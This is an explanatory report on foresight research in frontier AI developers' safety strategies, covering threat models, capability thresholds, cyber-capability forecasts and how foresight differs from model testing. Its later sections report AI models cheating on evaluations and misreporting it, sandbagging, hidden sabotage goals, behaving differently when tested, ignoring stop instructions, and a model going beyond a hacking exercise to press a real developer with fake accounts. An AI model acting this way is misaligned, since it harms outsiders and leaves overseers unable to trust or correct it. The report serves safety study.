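# Foresight Research in Frontier AI Developers' Safety Strategies

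## What foresight research is and who does it

Foresight research studies risks from AI systems that do not exist yet. Developers do it so that preparation can start before the risks are present. A team might ask how a future model could help someone attack a power grid, how many months away such a model is, and which safeguards take so long to build that work has to begin now. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which train some of the most capable AI models, all describe such work in their public accounts of how they handle safety.

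The term "foresight research" comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In September 2023 the UK's technology secretary asked the company to set out its approach to seven areas of safety before an international AI safety summit. The company's reply, *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), listed "conducting foresight research" among the ways it had been trying to get ahead of risks, along with building tools and frameworks and designing organisational practices. The reply did not define the term, but the surrounding text makes its meaning fairly clear. The company wrote that developers must "look ahead and anticipate possible future risks", including both existing problems that may grow and new kinds of risk. Its examples of new risks were models that could carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, help develop weapons or operate other high-risk AI systems. The company thought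 the models of 2023 were unlikely to need the new precautions it was designing, but it wanted to start on them anyway.

The term was still in use two years later, when *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) listed foresight research as one part of Google DeepMind's strategy and "rigorous testing of our models" as another. Other companies use different terms, such as preparedness and threat modelling at OpenAI, and forecasting and early warning at Anthropic.

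What counts as a future system depends on when the research is done. In 2023, Google DeepMind was anticipating models that would remember, plan and use outside tools. By February 2026, Google's *Progress Report* (2026) described such agents as products, including one built into the Chrome browser. The company's foresight research had moved on to other questions, such as what happens when many agents trade with one another faster than people can supervise.

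### Four basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It reaches new capabilities first, so it can't learn from other developers' experience with them, as later developers can.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks. It sets out in advance which conditions will trigger action and who will make the decision. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

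A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI capability could lead to a particular harm, including who acts and what they still lack. A homeowner reasons the same way when working out that a burglar could get in through the bathroom window, but only with a ladder. The homeowner then knows to lock up the ladder.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards or a new decision. Parents set a similar threshold when they agree to lock up the medicines once their toddler can climb onto a chair. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

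### Why developers start before the evidence is in

The difficulty of changing a technology in time is named after David Collingridge, a British academic who wrote about how societies control technology. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes him as writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. An AI model is easiest to change before or during training, when the developer can still alter the data or the method, or decide not to build the model at all. After release, the developer knows far more about the model's effects, but customers have already built products and habits around it.

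*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) applies the Collingridge dilemma to safety testing at Google DeepMind and responds to it with tests at several points in a model's life. Tests during training can still shape the model, while later tests measure actual harm more accurately. The early tests are useful only if earlier research has identified which signals in a partly trained model point to later harm. The role of foresight is to supply some of this missing knowledge while change is still easy. Collingridge did not consider the dilemma hopeless, and argued for forms of governance that adapt as evidence comes in.

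Google DeepMind researchers gave a second reason in April 2025, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.) The paper deals only with harms large enough to significantly damage humanity. Shah and colleagues say that developers face an "evidence dilemma" with such harms, in which they have to research and prepare safeguards before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that make the safeguards necessary. This claim is stricter than Collingridge's, because his dilemma leaves room for a late and expensive repair, while Shah and colleagues argue that nobody can wait for severe harm to happen before deciding how to respond.

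Shah and colleagues limit that argument, which on its own would justify preparing for almost anything because it requires no evidence that the danger is near. They prioritise risks for which they can foresee how the necessary capability might arise, and leave more speculative ones, including novel risks from AI far beyond human ability, to later work. They also favour safeguards that engineers can add quickly to current training methods over approaches that might offer firmer guarantees but may not be ready in time, because they are uncertain about timing and find it plausible that powerful AI systems will arrive by 2030.

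The plan relies on an assumption the paper calls approximate continuity. Under this assumption, if computing power and research effort rise gradually, general capabilities should rise without large jumps, so a developer can plan for what the next several increases in scale might plausibly bring and put off the rest. If a single step instead led from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, the paper says some major problem would very likely have gone unforeseen. Continuity does not guarantee much warning in calendar time. The paper also describes it as plausible that AI systems will automate AI research and speed it up drastically, in which case capabilities could climb step by step and still leave people little time to react to each step.

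### What the work produces

Foresight research usually starts with a list of risks. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a DeepMind survey published the year before ChatGPT appeared, sorted risks into six areas so that organisations could act on foreseeable problems. Such a list helps a developer decide where to look, but it gives little information about how likely or how close each danger is.

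Threat models add the detail. For deliberate misuse, Shah and colleagues want them to describe what kinds of people might be involved, how the AI system can help them, what they do with that help, and how much damage to expect. For the attack on a power grid, the threat model might show that a certain group has the motive and the access but cannot find unknown flaws in the control software. An AI model that could find such flaws would give the group the ability it lacks, so that ability becomes a candidate for a capability threshold. The developer then looks for a test score that can stand in for it.

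The next step is to forecast when models will reach the threshold. Shah and colleagues say developers can use this forecast to determine when the safeguards must be ready. If a safeguard takes nine months to build and models are forecast to reach the threshold in a year, the team has about three months of slack, assuming the forecast is right.

The last product is a list of research priorities, mostly things the team found it could not yet measure or prevent. In 2023, Google DeepMind's top priority was testing for dangerous abilities in biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion and manipulation, and autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help).

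### OpenAI

OpenAI announced a team called Preparedness in October 2023, led by Aleksander Madry of MIT. Its task was to "track, evaluate, forecast and protect against" catastrophic risks in four categories: persuasion tailored to individuals, cybersecurity, autonomous replication, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company also ran a public contest to find risks it might have missed, with $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best entries. Hundreds of people entered, and about 70% of them stressed that OpenAI's models could make malicious people more persuasive, a risk already listed first among OpenAI's four categories.

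According to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*, OpenAI later moved Madry, the team's leader, to work on AI reasoning, and other researchers in the team left soon after. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as Head of Preparedness, a post it had advertised at $550,000 a year plus equity.

OpenAI's job advertisement *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, online in July 2026, is the fullest public description of foresight as a job. The threat modeler would "own" the company's whole approach to identifying, modelling and forecasting severe risks. This included writing threat models for misuse, such as biological and cyber attacks, and for loss of control over AI systems. The threat modeler would also check that OpenAI's tests covered the risks in those models and help estimate how much risk remained once safeguards were in place. The advertisement also asked for someone who could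 explain to colleagues the "why" and the "when" of expensive safeguards, and deciding when to start work on them involves forecasting.

In July 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was merging its safety and research groups as Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety, left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported other departures, including that of the chief futurist, Joshua Achiam. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. But an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

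Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate subjects, but they disagree about whether that amounts to disbanding the team. The Next Web also reported that Scandinaro had moved to a narrower role focused on the implications of self-improving AI.

Splitting the work by subject can help because it puts risk analysts beside the engineers who build the systems, whereas a central team's warnings can be filed and ignored. But the threat modeler's job was to rank all the subjects against each other, and OpenAI named no one in its reply below Jain who does that now.

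### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind spreads foresight work over several groups. In its 2023 statement, it described a Responsible Development and Innovation team that assesses in writing the risks and benefits of each model researchers propose to build or update. Other teams study ethics, the effects of AI on society, and governance. Weidinger and colleagues think foresight works best in teams that combine people who understand what is new in the technology with people who understand how harm arises in society. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) described their group as the company's main team working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI, with a part devoted to what they call frontier safety.

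Two councils oversaw these teams in 2024. The Responsibility and Safety Council was a panel of senior staff that reviewed projects on ethical and safety grounds. The company's *Responsibility & Safety* page listed its co-chairs as Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility. The AGI Safety Council dealt with extreme risks. Both councils could request research as well as review it. When reviews of early models that handled both images and text showed that the company lacked good ways to measure bias in them, researchers developed some.

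In December 2025, Isaac and Larter wrote that the Responsibility and Safety Council was still responsible for monitoring emerging risk. But Google's February 2026 report introduces an AGI Futures Council, which advises on long-term opportunities and risks. Its members are senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The report's description of Google's governance forums does not mention the AGI Safety Council, so it is unclear whether the AGI Futures Council replaced it.

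### Anthropic and the other developers

In March 2026 Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute, led by company co-founder Jack Clark. It combined three existing teams: the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of current models; Societal Impacts, which studies how people use AI; and Economic Research, which tracks AI's effects on jobs and the economy. By this report's definition, most of this work is research on the present, not foresight. The clearest example of foresight was a new effort to forecast AI progress, which the Institute was still setting up at launch.

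*Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*, the research agenda that followed in May, looks further ahead. In it, Anthropic (2026) asks which measurements could give early warning that AI systems have begun to improve themselves in a compounding way, and how company leaders, boards and governments could hold a "fire drill" for that event. The agenda does not answer these questions.

Much less is public about comparable teams at Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, though any of the four may have one. Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices, in 2023, but Microsoft's membership does not show who at the company does foresight research or how they do it.

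### Size and influence

None of the three better-documented companies gives a headcount or budget for foresight work in these accounts. Google DeepMind's April 2025 safety paper has thirty authors, which gives some idea of scale, but the paper is mostly about technical safeguards and does not show how many of them work on forecasts or threat models. OpenAI's advertisement for a threat modeler lists a salary from $325,000 plus equity but no team size.

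The influence of foresight research is even harder for outsiders to judge, because nearly all the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Google DeepMind wrote in 2023 that its research informs the decisions of the Responsibility and Safety Council. Anthropic writes that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes" and expects its work to inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company's actions in line with humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's most concrete example is its analysis of cyber threats, which informed Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations early use of a model with strong hacking abilities so that they could secure their software. This analysis affected how the company released a model, but it may have relied more on studying a model that already existed than on forecasting.

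## How foresight differs from testing current models

In testing, which developers usually call evaluation, engineers give an existing model tasks and record what it does. Foresight researchers have no model to run, so they reason from trends, expert opinion and what they know about the people who might misuse a future system.

| | Foresight research | Testing a current model |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A class of future systems, such as models that can find unknown software flaws unaided | One model, often one version of it |
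| Evidence | Trends, expert judgement, threat models and past incidents | The model's recorded behaviour on chosen tasks |
| Output | A list of risks, a capability threshold or a forecast date | A score, or a judgement that the model is above or below a threshold |
| When an error shows | Often months or years later, once the systems exist | Sometimes within days of release, unless the fault is rare or the model hides it |
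| Decision served | What to research and build now, and when to start | Whether to release this model, and with which safeguards |

Errors in foresight can take longer to discover than errors in testing. If testers underrate a model's hacking skill, outside researchers may discover the mistake soon after its release, and the developer can still restrict access. If a foresight team leaves a risk off its list, it may find out only when a model causes the harm, which is too late to prepare. False alarms are even harder to recognise, because when a predicted harm does not occur, the prediction may have been wrong or the safeguards may have worked.

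### Help with cyberattacks, studied both ways

A foresight team starts by asking who would want to shut down a hospital's computers and what stops them now. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses this kind of analysis to set a threshold. Google maps the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one. This lets Google define a threshold before any model reaches it. For example, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

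The team then needs to estimate when a capability will arrive. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 newer models had brought the estimate below five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Kumail Shah, 2026) gives the revised estimate as 4.7 months.

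Suppose a dangerous attack takes eight times as long as the longest task that current models can complete. The length of task they can complete must then double three times, which takes 24 months at the old estimate of eight months per doubling and about 14 at the new estimate of 4.7. A company whose safeguards take 18 months to build would have six months to spare if the old estimate were right, and would be about four months late if the new one were. AISI could correct its estimate fairly quickly because each new model adds a point to the trend, but a gap in a list of risks produces no such data.

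A tester has one model attack a target. In May 2026 AISI reported that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model at the centre of Project Glasswing, had completed two simulated networks: The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. The earlier version was only about a month old. Extrapolating from a doubling time could not have predicted which version would solve Cooling Tower.

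However, the score doesn't show when cheaper or less closely guarded models will be able to do the same, which a power company would want to know. Anthropic can use the score to decide who should have access to that version, but the doubling time is more useful for deciding when to start building defences against its successors.

### How Google DeepMind connects the two

Weidinger and colleagues (2024) describe a safety testing process at Google DeepMind in which foresight comes before measurement. Staff first look for possible risks, then decide which ones deserve attention, then measure them. They look for risks by anticipating harms from the technology and by monitoring incidents involving AI systems already in use. Monitoring also shows whether the anticipated harms occur, and in what form. For example, based on experience with earlier models, testers expected people to ask Gemini, Google's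 main family of models, about medicine, jobs and current affairs, so they concentrated on those subjects.

Weidinger and colleagues use "foresight" a little more broadly than this report does. They include research into the historical reasons AI systems work less well for marginalised groups. Such research explains a harm people have already observed, so it is foresight only to the extent that the same causes will affect future models.

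For the measuring stage, the paper distinguishes development evaluations from assurance evaluations. The team building a model regularly runs development evaluations on checkpoints, which are versions saved during development, to see whether the model is improving and what to fix. Assurance evaluations inform the decision about public release and use prompts that the development team can't see.

The separation protects against two known problems. One is contamination, in which test questions end up in the training data and the model scores well because it has seen them. The other is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Suppose a development team finds that a model fails 40 of 200 prompts about child safety, and trains it until it passes them all. The team still doesn't know whether the model has learned to handle the subject or only those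 200 prompts, and testing it on fresh prompts helps them find out.

Both kinds of evaluation study a current model, so neither is foresight. Google's later documents keep the same order. Its 2026 framework separates identifying risks from assessing a model, and the part of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks covers threat modelling before comparing the model with any threshold.

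### Work that contains both

Early warning evaluations test how close a current model is to a capability threshold. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced them, it planned to run them often enough to have notice before a model reached the threshold. The measurement is ordinary testing, but developers need foresight to build the threat model that determines the tasks and to infer from today's score what a later model will do. That inference can change even if the score stays the same. For example, under the 2026 framework, Google may test more often or move its alert thresholds if AI progress speeds up.

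Some researchers deliberately build a model with a trait they fear so they can study it. They often call it a model organism, the term biologists use for laboratory species such as mice and fruit flies. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI, did this in 2025. They gave a model the hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical "GPT-5", then put it through safety training. The training suppressed the goal but didn't fully erase it, and adversarial prompts brought the sabotage back.

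The foresight here is the idea that a future model might acquire such a goal without anyone implanting it, together with the question of whether known training methods would remove it. The experiment gives evidence about the remedy. It gives almost none about how likely the trait is to arise, and a goal that develops by itself might respond differently to training. Developers do reason from artificial cases to real ones, though. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the company's experience with deliberately adversarial training as one reason to think severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "somewhat unlikely" in its models. (Misalignment means goals or behaviour that the developer did not intend.)

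Red teams attack or stress a model to find its weaknesses. When they probe current models, as Anthropic's Frontier Red Team does, they are testing. Their work becomes foresight when they argue that ordinary users will soon get from a cheaper model what experts can now get only with great effort. In AISI's cyber work, the trend estimate limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), but some experiments allowed up to 100 million. Showing that a current model succeeds with the larger limit is testing, while predicting that later models will succeed with the smaller one is foresight.

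### A benchmark with "foresight" in its name

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "foresight" in yet another sense. The benchmark, released in Beijing in February, tests 22 existing models from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. It covers 94 kinds of risk, including privacy, hate speech, robots, loss of control and self-replication. The researchers also tried five jailbreak methods, which are ways of wording or disguising a request to get past a model's safeguards.

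Most models did well on familiar harms when nobody tried to jailbreak them, but their results differed widely under jailbreaks. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 4.33% to 33.07% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 11.67% to 45.33% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, but only from zero to 0.07% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Requests for dangerous scientific help succeeded roughly a quarter of the time even without a jailbreak. In a test of whether models obey a human's instruction to stop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 2% of cases and GPT-5.2 failed in every case.

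Some categories are less convincing than others. To measure risks from weak human supervision, Tong and colleagues used GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and reported failure rates above 70% for nearly every model. A model that gets such questions wrong may well mislead a supervisor who can't check the answers, but its failure rate doesn't show how the model behaves when nobody is watching.

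Tong and colleagues used foresight in choosing the benchmark's categories. They criticise earlier benchmarks for concentrating on known hazards, and they added tests for dangers that may become serious as AI systems gain autonomy. But the benchmark gives no forecast of when that will happen, and a good score for GPT-5.2 would have shown little about the models that replaced it later in the year. They also published the benchmark openly, which lets others check it but makes contamination more likely.

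### What testing misses

Testers can measure only what someone has thought to measure. In December 2026, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to know how models would behave across "far more situations than we can ever test". РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reported that the company builds its fixed tests around problems it already knows about.

Tests sometimes reveal a risk by accident. In 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) described one case in which the model used fake accounts to press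 a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI had set out to measure hacking skill, and learned how the model treated strangers only because it had left internet access on. It no longer does this by default.

Even the planned measurement can be wrong. AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each and found that all five cheated, for example by looking up answers or probing the software that ran the test. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) notes that cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they identified their cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. A few months earlier, Tong and colleagues had found cheating rates below 2% with ImpossibleBench, an existing benchmark of impossible tasks, though they used different models and tasks. AISI treats its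 results as a lower bound because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

OpenAI now also gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for bad behaviour beyond a fixed list. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. But the findings depend on how much access and computing power the agents get, and they don't show how common the behaviour is in real use. A safety argument based on tests therefore still needs someone to judge that the search covered the right dangers. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report makes this judgement explicit by including "threat modeling is sufficient" among the eight claims in its argument about misalignment.

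A series of tests can also fail to predict a sudden change. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) describes biological tests in which each new Anthropic model does moderately better than the last. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the next threshold, but he expects that some later model will make a step change, and he is not convinced that such tests will catch it in advance.

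### When models recognise a test

A test is weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is a test. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models get better at detecting tests with each generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools, or obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour, so a setting that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

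A common worry is that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In the 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, safety training cut the rate of covert actions, such as lying or deliberately breaking rules, from 13.0% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3. But covert actions increased when the researchers removed signs of test awareness from the model's written reasoning, and decreased when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising tests, and that part might not carry over to real use.

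Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction in November 2026. They compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although they mentioned being tested far more often there. How they interpreted the test's purpose seems to have mattered more. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Still, if awareness of being tested can raise or lower scores, developers can't correct for it by reducing every safety score by a fixed amount.

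Anthropic has measured how often a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. Using tools that read a model's internal activity, it linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this made the model look safer or more dangerous. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a similar problem. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi finds much higher awareness than before and evidence in both directions about its effect.

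Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that a model could also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score could then mean that the model lacks the ability or is hiding it. This uncertainty already affects how experts interpret results. AISI and Anthropic agree that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 after the hacking incident, but disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement.

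### What a forecast cannot establish

AISI has published both a forecast and a set of tests on whether people will be able to oversee AI systems. Its May 2026 forecast, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how well oversight would hold up as capabilities advance and how it might degrade. In one common form of oversight, an AI model reviews another model's actions and written reasoning, and blocks harmful actions before they take effect. This works less well if the written reasoning stops reflecting what the reviewed model is doing.

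The May report could not establish whether this had happened in any particular model. AISI needed tests for that, and it tracked the relevant properties in models before their release. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of these properties were weakening. The technical paper behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. The forecast was right about the direction of change and helped AISI decide what to measure, but it underestimated the speed of some changes.

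The Standard's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports on a letter from AISI that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, quoted to a parliamentary committee. AISI said it was "highly uncertain" but believed capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Tests on today's models can't fully settle whether those techniques will be adequate, because a technique that works on them may fail on a stronger model. A forecast can give developers a reason to start work on a replacement early, but they will have to test the stronger model to find out whether they need it.

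## Identifying risks before the capability exists

Someone has to think of a danger before anyone can forecast it or test for it. This work has five steps: scanning for signals, listing possible harms, writing scenarios, building threat models, and deciding which risks deserve more work. The steps overlap in practice. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that most standard techniques yield information for several stages at once.

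### From first signals to a short list

Scanning collects any hint of a new kind of harm, such as a research result, a report of misuse or odd behaviour in a test. It produces a set of observations that someone thinks need explaining. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, lists literature reviews, market analyses, expert advice and monitoring after release among the sources for its risk assessments. Public databases of AI incidents help, but they can't include kinds of incident that haven't happened yet. Many also depend on voluntary reports, so they favour the cases that drew attention over the most likely or most harmful ones.

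Listing starts with these observations and adds risks the team imagines, usually with methods borrowed from safety engineering. In a structured what-if session, a leader offers prompt words such as "timing" or "amount", and the group asks what would happen if the system acted too late or did more than the user wanted. Fishbone analysis starts from a harm, drawn as the head of a fish, and works back to possible causes, drawn as the bones. Ziosi and colleagues report that it works well for very uncertain subjects but poorly for risks that arise from interaction, such as companies racing one another. Existing catalogues of risks reduce blind spots, though they can look more complete than they are. This step produces a risk register, which records each risk, the team's assumptions and how the team found the risk.

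A scenario turns one entry in the register into a particular course of events, with people, a place and consequences. Writing several is useful because a safeguard that would help in most of them is a better choice than one that would help in only one. Forecasters also use scenarios to estimate dates. In threat modeling, analysts then use the scenarios to work out what prevents the harm today. They describe the missing ability, and the developer can derive a capability threshold from that description.

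The last step is to sort the risks from all the threat models into those to measure now, those to study further and those to leave to other people.

### A threat model for fraud

DeepMind's 2021 survey, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, contains the elements of a simple threat model. At the time, most scams began with an automated message and switched to a human once the victim replied.

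The actor is a criminal group with a long mailing list and few staff. To steal money, it has to choose targets, contact them, win their trust over several messages, persuade them to pay and move the money out of reach. If it sends 100,000 messages a day and 1% of people reply, it has 1,000 conversations to keep up. Ten staff who can each manage 20 conversations could handle only 200 of them, leaving 800 replies unanswered.

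Conversation is therefore the group's bottleneck. An AI model that could hold a convincing exchange with a stranger over many rounds without human help would remove it, and the same ten people could then reach five times as many victims. Partial automation would also help the group, since a model could handle the first few rounds and pass only the most gullible respondents on to a person.

This threat model could be wrong about what limits the group. If banks stop most of the payments, the group's main difficulty is moving money, and a more fluent chatbot would help it little. A developer that had set its threshold on conversational ability would then be tracking the wrong capability. Much of the work in threat modelling is checking this assumption with people who know the crime.

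OpenAI's threat model for biological weapons has the same structure. The lower of the two thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns novices with basic technical training. These novices mostly lack expertise, and the capability to watch for is a model's ability to help them overcome that gap when the tools available in 2021 could not.

### What DeepMind expected in 2021

The 2021 survey is also a good historical test of foresight because it was written before ChatGPT. DeepMind's researchers collected 21 risks from work in AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, and studies of race and gender, and from civil society groups and news reports. They labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated".

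| Risk area | Examples, with the label given in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes, and norms that leave some people out (observed) |
| Information hazards | Leaking private data (observed); inferring private traits or secrets (anticipated) |
| Misinformation | False information, including bad medical or legal advice (observed) |
| Malicious uses | Cheaper disinformation, scams, malware, surveillance and censorship (anticipated) |
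| Human-computer interaction | Relying too much on a chatbot that seems human (anticipated) |
| Automation, access and environment | Energy and water use (observed); worse jobs and damage to creative work (anticipated) |

The observed risks required less foresight. A chatbot called Lee Luda had already given out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. But the researchers also had to judge whether these problems would last, and they judged well on misinformation. They concluded from how language models work that larger models would not fully solve the problem. A model trained on "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may assign a fairly high probability to "Leila owns a cat", although nobody said so. Four years later, *RealHarm* (2025), a collection of failures in language model applications, linked its most common hazard to made-up claims of this kind. Of the incidents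 it covered, 19% led to a patch and 12% to a complete shutdown of the system.

Of the risks DeepMind anticipated, cyberattacks have materialized most clearly, and in a much stronger form than it described. In 2021 a person had to correct most code that models wrote, and the researchers thought future tools might produce simple working programs with less and less help. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's Astra model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic found its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. DeepMind's survey assumed that a malicious user would direct the attack, and none of its 21 headings covers a break-in of this kind.

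Predictions about disinformation have a more mixed record. The predicted misuse has occurred, and OpenAI now investigates influence operations that use its products. But in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar says it was premature to project that synthetic content would destroy democratic institutions by itself. DeepMind's researchers were more careful, noting that some experts expected hired humans to remain cheaper than AI.

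Other predictions in the survey are harder to check. Its example of over-reliance was a chatbot that claims to be a qualified therapist when a user asks for therapy. OpenAI now studies how its models affect emotional well-being, which shows that the company takes the concern seriously but not how much harm occurs. The researchers considered widespread unemployment relatively unlikely in the short to medium term and worried more about inequality. Judging whether they were right would require separating the effect of language models on wages from other influences.

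The researchers deliberately left out harms from training, models that combine language with images or robotics, and risks that depended on capabilities several years away. The last exclusion turned out to matter most. No heading covered AI agents that ignore their instructions or hide what they can do, or models that help a novice make a biological weapon. The entry on weapons was about computer code, such as code for autonomous weapons. Two years later, OpenAI included biological threats in its first set of tracked risks.

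The survey describes early evidence of one of the risks it missed, that a model might deceive its developers. In a 2017 experiment, negotiating programs learned to deceive each other although nobody had designed them to. The survey classified this under the exploitation of users' trust, as a sign that chatbots might learn to nudge people into revealing private information, and did not consider that developers might be deceived too. A team can notice relevant evidence and still miss its most important implication because of how it classifies that evidence.

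The survey can't be scored precisely because it gave no dates or probabilities for its risks, and a category as broad as "disseminating false or misleading information" was almost certain to prove correct. A stricter test is whether such categories fit the incidents that followed. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) describes an attempt to sort 499 publicly reported incidents using a combination of several earlier lists of harms. The combined list needed substantial changes, including a new category for privacy and security. DeepMind's 2021 list had included privacy, so not everyone had overlooked that risk.

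### Choosing which risks to work on

A list of 21 risks is too long for a company to build severe-risk safeguards against every item. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has given its closest attention to capabilities whose risks meet five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
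- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools (such as those of 2021) could not produce the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that actor.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it once the process had begun.

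The fraud example meets some of these criteria. The path to harm is clear, a developer could measure how well a model keeps up a deceptive conversation, and the low cost might count as new. But one group's thefts fall far short of hundreds of billions of dollars, and banks can tighten their checks as losses mount. Under these criteria, OpenAI would leave fraud to its ordinary work against misuse.

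Capabilities that meet all five criteria become Tracked Categories. OpenAI named three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It measures them before each release that might cross a new threshold and prepares safeguards in advance. Five others became Research Categories, for which OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long harmful plan without human direction
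- sandbagging
- autonomous replication and adaptation
- undermining safeguards, for example by colluding with the models meant to supervise it
- nuclear and radiological threats

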